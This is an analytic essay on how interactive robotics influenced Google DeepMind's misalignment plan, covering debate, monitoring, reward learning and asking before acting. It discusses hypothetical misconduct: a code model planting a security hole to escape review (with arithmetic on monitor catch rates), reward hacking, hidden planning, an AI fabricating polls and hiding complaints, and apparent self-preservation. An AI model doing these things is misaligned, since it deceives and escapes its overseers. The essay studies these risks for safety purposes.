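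Her main example came from Shah, and the 2025 plan includes a version of it. A model writes changes to a company's code, human programmers review them, and the developers reward the model when a change is deployed. Reviewers miss some subtle faults, so the model learns to write efficient code with tests that are easy to pass. The developers come to trust it, give it more permissions and check less of its work. The model's best way to get many changes deployed is now to insert a security hole that later lets it deploy code without review.

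Suppose the model can get 10 changes a week through review, or 500 in 50 weeks. It could instead spend the first week planting the vulnerability. If nobody notices, it deploys 1,000 changes a week for the other 49 weeks, or 49,000 in total. If somebody notices, the developers shut it down and it deploys nothing. If only deployed changes count, the vulnerability is worth planting when the chance of going unnoticed is above 500 / 49,000, or about 1%.

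Feedback will plausibly reward some bad work. Dragan cited a study by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere in which RLHF made a model better according to human evaluators but worse at the actual task. She also described a model that is asked to book her a table at a full restaurant. It replaces someone else's reservation with hers, and she gives it a thumbs up when she sees her name on the list.

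The next step is much less certain, because the model has to acquire the goal of getting changes deployed and pursue it for months. It could instead learn a habit of writing code that reviewers accept. Dragan moves quickly from the reward that developers learn to the goal that the model pursues, and says she is using the word "reward" very liberally. But a trained model doesn't automatically pursue the reward it was trained on. In the example, a model that looks only one week ahead never plants the vulnerability, because it would lose 10 changes and gain none.

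Shah and colleagues treat this as a separate question. Training is usually consistent with several goals, and *goal misgeneralisation* means that the model learns one its developers didn't intend. They thought it was somewhere between very unlikely and plausible that this would produce harmful long-term goals, depending on the model and how people used it. They had not seen it happen by April 2025. The argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for such a model, even though one may never appear.

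Developers will almost certainly give useful models more permissions. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar had reported that their team had helped build monitoring into agents that Google uses internally. Monitoring makes it harder to plant a vulnerability unnoticed, but with the numbers above, the monitors would have to catch about 99 attempts in 100 before planting one stopped being worthwhile.

Dragan said people often ask how a model could work out such a scheme in a situation absent from its training. One of her answers is that predicting text well may require predicting what people will do next, so a model could learn to plan towards goals in order to do this. Later training would then only have to direct this ability at a goal that produces good behaviour in training, and the model wouldn't have to discover the scheme by trial and error.

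Alternatively, developers might build the ability themselves by training a model with AlphaZero-style search on many different goals. Dragan credited this idea to "Cassidy", presumably Cassidy Laidlaw, whose Minecraft assistant learned with a similar kind of search. Shah and Farquhar report a proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world. The proof supports part of Dragan's answer, though an agent can have such a model without a harmful goal.

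If a model plans in its *chain of thought*, the text it writes before answering, people can read the plan. Dragan worried more about planning hidden inside the network. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model can't do sufficiently hard tasks without reasoning in its chain of thought, so the text should be informative in many of the most worrying cases. They are also preparing for future models whose reasoning people can't read.

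If a model has the wrong goal, can plan and can predict that people would object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing. Dragan argued that a model that doesn't expect objections has no such reason. If it wrongly inferred that people wanted endless code changes, it would make them openly, and people could correct it. Openness helps when people can undo the mistake, but they have no time to intervene when a robot openly knocks down the house of cards. Dragan therefore also assumed that developers would train models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions.

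Another common objection is that a model clever enough to plant a vulnerability should be clever enough to know that nobody wants it. Dragan agreed, so the later fear concerns a model that does know this. Her answer is convincing for obvious cases such as a flood of useless code, but less so for questions such as how much discomfort a passenger will accept. A model might get those wrong even if it is very good at programming.

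It also isn't always clear what a model knows. Dragan described asking one whether it would make people merely think they were happy if really improving their lives were too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, but yes when it could only answer yes or no. She took this to show why developers couldn't yet ask a model what people want and train it towards the answer. It is also a reason to doubt that the model had one consistent view of what people want. When a listener asked how a model would know it was doing wrong, she said she had no idea what models know about human values.

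Machines can still misunderstand what people want, as earlier researchers feared. Shah and Farquhar's team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the cause was ambiguous instructions. This is closer to a robot misunderstanding "clean up" than to a model hiding a goal. One case isn't enough to tell which problem is more common, but it shows that people need to investigate suspicious behaviour before deciding what caused it.

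### Where the parts of the plan came from

In the talk, Dragan divided the dangers of AI into misuse, systemic risks, accidents and misalignment, and the 2025 plan uses nearly the same four groups. The plan calls accidents *mistakes*, meaning harm that the system didn't know it would cause. In misalignment, the system does know. Knowing here includes cases where the system could in principle have predicted the harm from something in the model or its training.

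If a robot destroyed the house of cards because nothing in the robot or its training indicated that the cards mattered, that would be a mistake. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from them unlikely. The plan therefore deals mainly with Dragan's later fear and largely sets aside the one she brought from robotics.

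Its defence against misalignment has two parts. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goal, then limit the damage it could do if they fail. The citations give a rough idea of where the methods came from:

| Part of the plan | Main source of the methods | Contribution from interactive robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | RLHF research | Corrections as a richer kind of feedback |
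| Oversight, mainly debate | A 2018 proposal by Irving and others, and complexity theory | None apparent |
| Interpretability | Research on the insides of neural networks | None apparent |
| Monitoring and access control | Computer security and research on AI control | Safe fallbacks, so far without a clear way to use them |
| Capability tests | Research on dangerous capabilities | None apparent |
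| Safer design, such as asking for approval | Several groups working on corrigibility | Assistance games |

Shah and colleagues planned to work on *debate* more than any other method. In a debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judges the argument. If a model wrote a contract several thousand pages long, lawyers would need a very long time to check it all. But if another copy pointed to a flaw in a few lines, they would only have to check those lines. The judge doesn't have to understand everything the first model did if a false answer is harder to defend than to expose.

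The evidence for debate was mixed in 2025. In one experiment, training models to debate raised the accuracy of the AI model judging them by about 4%. In another, where the debaters had no information that the judge model lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. By July 2026 the oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments, but had not published them.

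On reward learning, Shah and colleagues point out that a person who chooses the better of two answers gives at most one bit of information, however long they thought about it. They suggest using corrections or comments in ordinary language, and cite the 2020 Berkeley paper that expressed many kinds of feedback in one formula. This proposal draws on robotics, but it is a small part of a large plan.

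Shah and colleagues borrow less fully from robot safety. When they discuss what should replace an action that a monitor blocks, they cite work by Bajcsy and others on calculating which states a system can still recover from. But they say it isn't clear how to apply this to the less structured tasks that language models do. ReGuard, the filter that Bajcsy and Fisac's groups later developed, only partly solves this problem.

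Capability tests support a different kind of argument, that a model can't cause severe harm even if it tries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concluded that one such argument lacked adequate evidence for its premise about how well ordinary oversight works.

The 2026 summary is further from robotics. Most of it describes monitoring, interpretability, alignment tests and work on Gemini's training. None of the team's listed research areas is devoted to assistance games or uncertainty about rewards. These ideas can still influence how researchers think, so that influence is worth looking for separately.

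### Whose head is the objective in?

Like the Berkeley work, the 2025 plan assumes that written and learned rewards can be wrong, but the intentions that count are usually the developer's. Shah and colleagues describe designers who have a policy in mind, such as being equally courteous to all users and following their instructions unless these conflict with another part of the policy. The company has to choose the policy because a chatbot, unlike a household robot, has no obvious owner and serves people who want different things.

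For hard questions, people may not have formed the objective yet. The plan's target is the judgement a person would give if they understood all of the model's reasons and could think about them for as long as they liked. Nobody has made that judgement, but human feedback can be evidence of what it would be.

A machine that infers what people really want may use its conclusion to overrule them. In one of the plan's scenarios, an AI system designs a city with the same layout in every neighbourhood. It predicts that most people would dislike this but would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. While at Berkeley, Dragan also listed an interest in assistants that empower people "without having to infer their intentions", which would avoid this danger.

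The habit was useful for explaining why developers shouldn't take a reward literally, but it is much less useful against Dragan's later fear. The mathematics of assistance games assumes that developers have already given the machine the goal of doing what the person wants, so the machine only has to learn what that is. In the code example, the model may already have accurate information about what people want, but training gave it a different goal.

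### Keeping several rewards in play

In 2024, a listener asked Dragan how to stop models from taking things to extremes. Drawing on a lesson from her time at Berkeley, she said developers should keep models uncertain about the reward function, because settling on a single estimate makes extreme behavior harder to prevent.

One of her examples was persuasion. A little persuasion can help a tutor, so people may rate it well in training, but those ratings don't show whether people would want a lot of it. Suppose two reward functions fit the ratings, and one unit of persuasion is worth 1 under both. Five units are worth 5 under the first function, where more is always better, but −9 under the second. A model that relies only on the first uses five units. A model that gives each function a probability of 50% expects five units to be worth −2, so it uses one.

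As with the robot and the lava, averaging makes the model cautious only if the bad possibility is bad enough. Dragan also acknowledged that uncertainty doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased. If people consistently prefer confident nonsense, a model can consider many possible rewards and still infer that they want it.

Shah and colleagues give uncertainty an important role but mostly apply it to monitoring. They want a lightweight AI monitor to check another model's actions and pass doubtful cases to a second check that takes more resources. Suppose letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as running the second check. The monitor should then request that check whenever it estimates the chance of harm at above 1%. The same reasoning led the table-clearing robot to ask about the glass. If the real chance is 5% but an overconfident monitor estimates 0.1%, it lets the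 action through.

The plan suggests that standard Bayesian methods are often hard to use at the scale of a language model. Researchers instead ask the model to state its uncertainty in words, or check whether its answers remain consistent. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a way of training Gemini on a full distribution over rewards, so Dragan's recommendation apparently remains untested where she most wanted to use it.

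### Asking before acting

The clearest robotics idea in the plan is that a system should ask before it does something consequential. Shah and colleagues cite the first paper on assistance games and Shah's 2020 work on them. They suggest that an AI agent could clarify what the user wants, explain what it intends to do and get approval before making an expensive purchase. If the user gives unexpectedly negative feedback, the agent could pause or act more cautiously.

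In an assistance game, the robot asks because it expects to gain from the answer, whereas under the plan, developers can train a model to ask by choosing suitable data and rewards, without changing the algorithm. They don't have to solve an assistance game, but they lose its guarantees and have to hope that a model trained to keep people informed will continue to do so in new situations.

This habit would help with the house of cards, because a robot that asks before destroying something gives its owner a chance to say no. It would do little against a model that intends to plant a vulnerability, since the model could ask permission for every harmless change and never mention the harmful one. Still, Shah and colleagues think that involving users may expose a model that isn't yet good at hiding its behaviour.

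Asking also takes people's time. As agents become more reliable, users may want them to work with fewer interruptions. According to the plan, developers will probably then have to decide how much convenience to give up for oversight.

### Studying the people who oversee the machine

Shah and colleagues consider the people who rate AI answers as well as the AI. For example, learned rewards often favour long answers, perhaps because informative answers tend to be longer or because tired raters use length as a shortcut. One remedy is to model raters' biases and correct for them. Shah and colleagues call learning such a model from data "ambitious" and cite the 2019 Berkeley experiments with simulated walkers.

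Shah and Farquhar describe their team's study of how AI assistance affected people checking facts in AI outputs. Showing people evidence the AI had found helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced overall accuracy.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. A rater who catches half of its errors and otherwise agrees with it is right 90% of the time. If extra details persuade the rater to agree every time, the rater's accuracy falls to 80%, no better than the AI alone. In 2012, some of the students who steered Dragan's robot arm deferred to an aggressive robot in much the same way.

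Of the five habits, this one has the best evidence of having helped. Only a study with people revealed that more information, which seems like an obvious improvement, could do harm. But Shah and colleagues connect this work mainly with human-computer interaction, and cite research on trust in automation from as early as 1994. So Google DeepMind's researchers could have learned to study raters without anyone from a robotics laboratory.

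### When robots didn't work

Roboticists also have good reason to doubt claims of rapid progress. In graduate school, Dragan's robots failed to pick things up and hit things they should have avoided. According to Brown, Dragan said that researchers at the time had to simplify robots' objectives before the robots could optimise them at all. This experience may be part of why she told the Future of Life Institute, in an undated statement, that she was "highly skeptical" of reaching general AI soon by extrapolating from current progress.

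In April 2025, Dragan co-authored a plan that treats it as plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because "plausible" doesn't mean likely and 30 co-authors needn't agree on a date. The plan's example of AGI also only has to match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which exclude pouring coffee. Still, her view of the urgency had clearly changed by 2024, when she was arguing about models that could pursue goals in new situations.

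Her doubt usefully directed attention to harms from narrow tools, which researchers could work on immediately. But slow progress with robot arms was poor evidence about systems that work with text.

Because the timing is uncertain, Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers could add to current systems at short notice. They still postpone some problems, such as the risk that models' goals change as they learn while carrying out tasks. In 2025 they thought models learned too little this way for their goals to change much, so they left the risk for later but wanted researchers to keep monitoring models' ability to learn during tasks.

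By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were preparing for the possibility that near-future Gemini models would drive AI research themselves. Their team had previously avoided working on Gemini's immediate problems because these seemed unlike the problems of future systems. They now think current models are similar enough to future ones for solutions to carry over. Roboticists also work by fixing the machine they have, but the team does so because it expects rapid progress.

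### Did robotics shape the agenda?

The best argument that it did is that much of the plan is about giving models the right training signal, and Dragan and Shah had both spent years studying what a machine should optimise. The code example also has the same structure as the lava problem from Dragan's talk. Training can't distinguish a goal of writing good code from a goal of getting code deployed if both lead to the same behaviour, just as Alice's training maps couldn't show whether she minded lava.

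The plan also calls for finding situations in which extra oversight would be especially informative, as He and Dragan's robot did in 2021 when it proposed new driving situations to a reward designer. But Shah and colleagues attribute the general idea to active learning, which machine-learning researchers had developed by the early 1990s. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the idea came from robotics.

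Shah and colleagues say their plan is most similar to one that Anthropic published in 2023, with more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. Anthropic isn't known to have had safety leaders from interactive robotics, so the similarity suggests that robotics didn't determine most of Google DeepMind's agenda. The extra emphasis suggests the same, because it is on subjects that draw heavily on computer security.

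The published evidence therefore suggests that robotics supplied leaders and a clear way of describing the problem, but few methods. The leaders may matter more than citations can show. According to Wiblin, Shah thinks implementing safety work within the competing constraints of a frontier company is a bigger challenge than working out what to do. Dragan said in 2024 that she often had to explain the dangers to senior executives at Google, and that her talk summarised the explanations they had found convincing. She had spent one day a week at Waymo for six years, which may have prepared her well for that part of the job.
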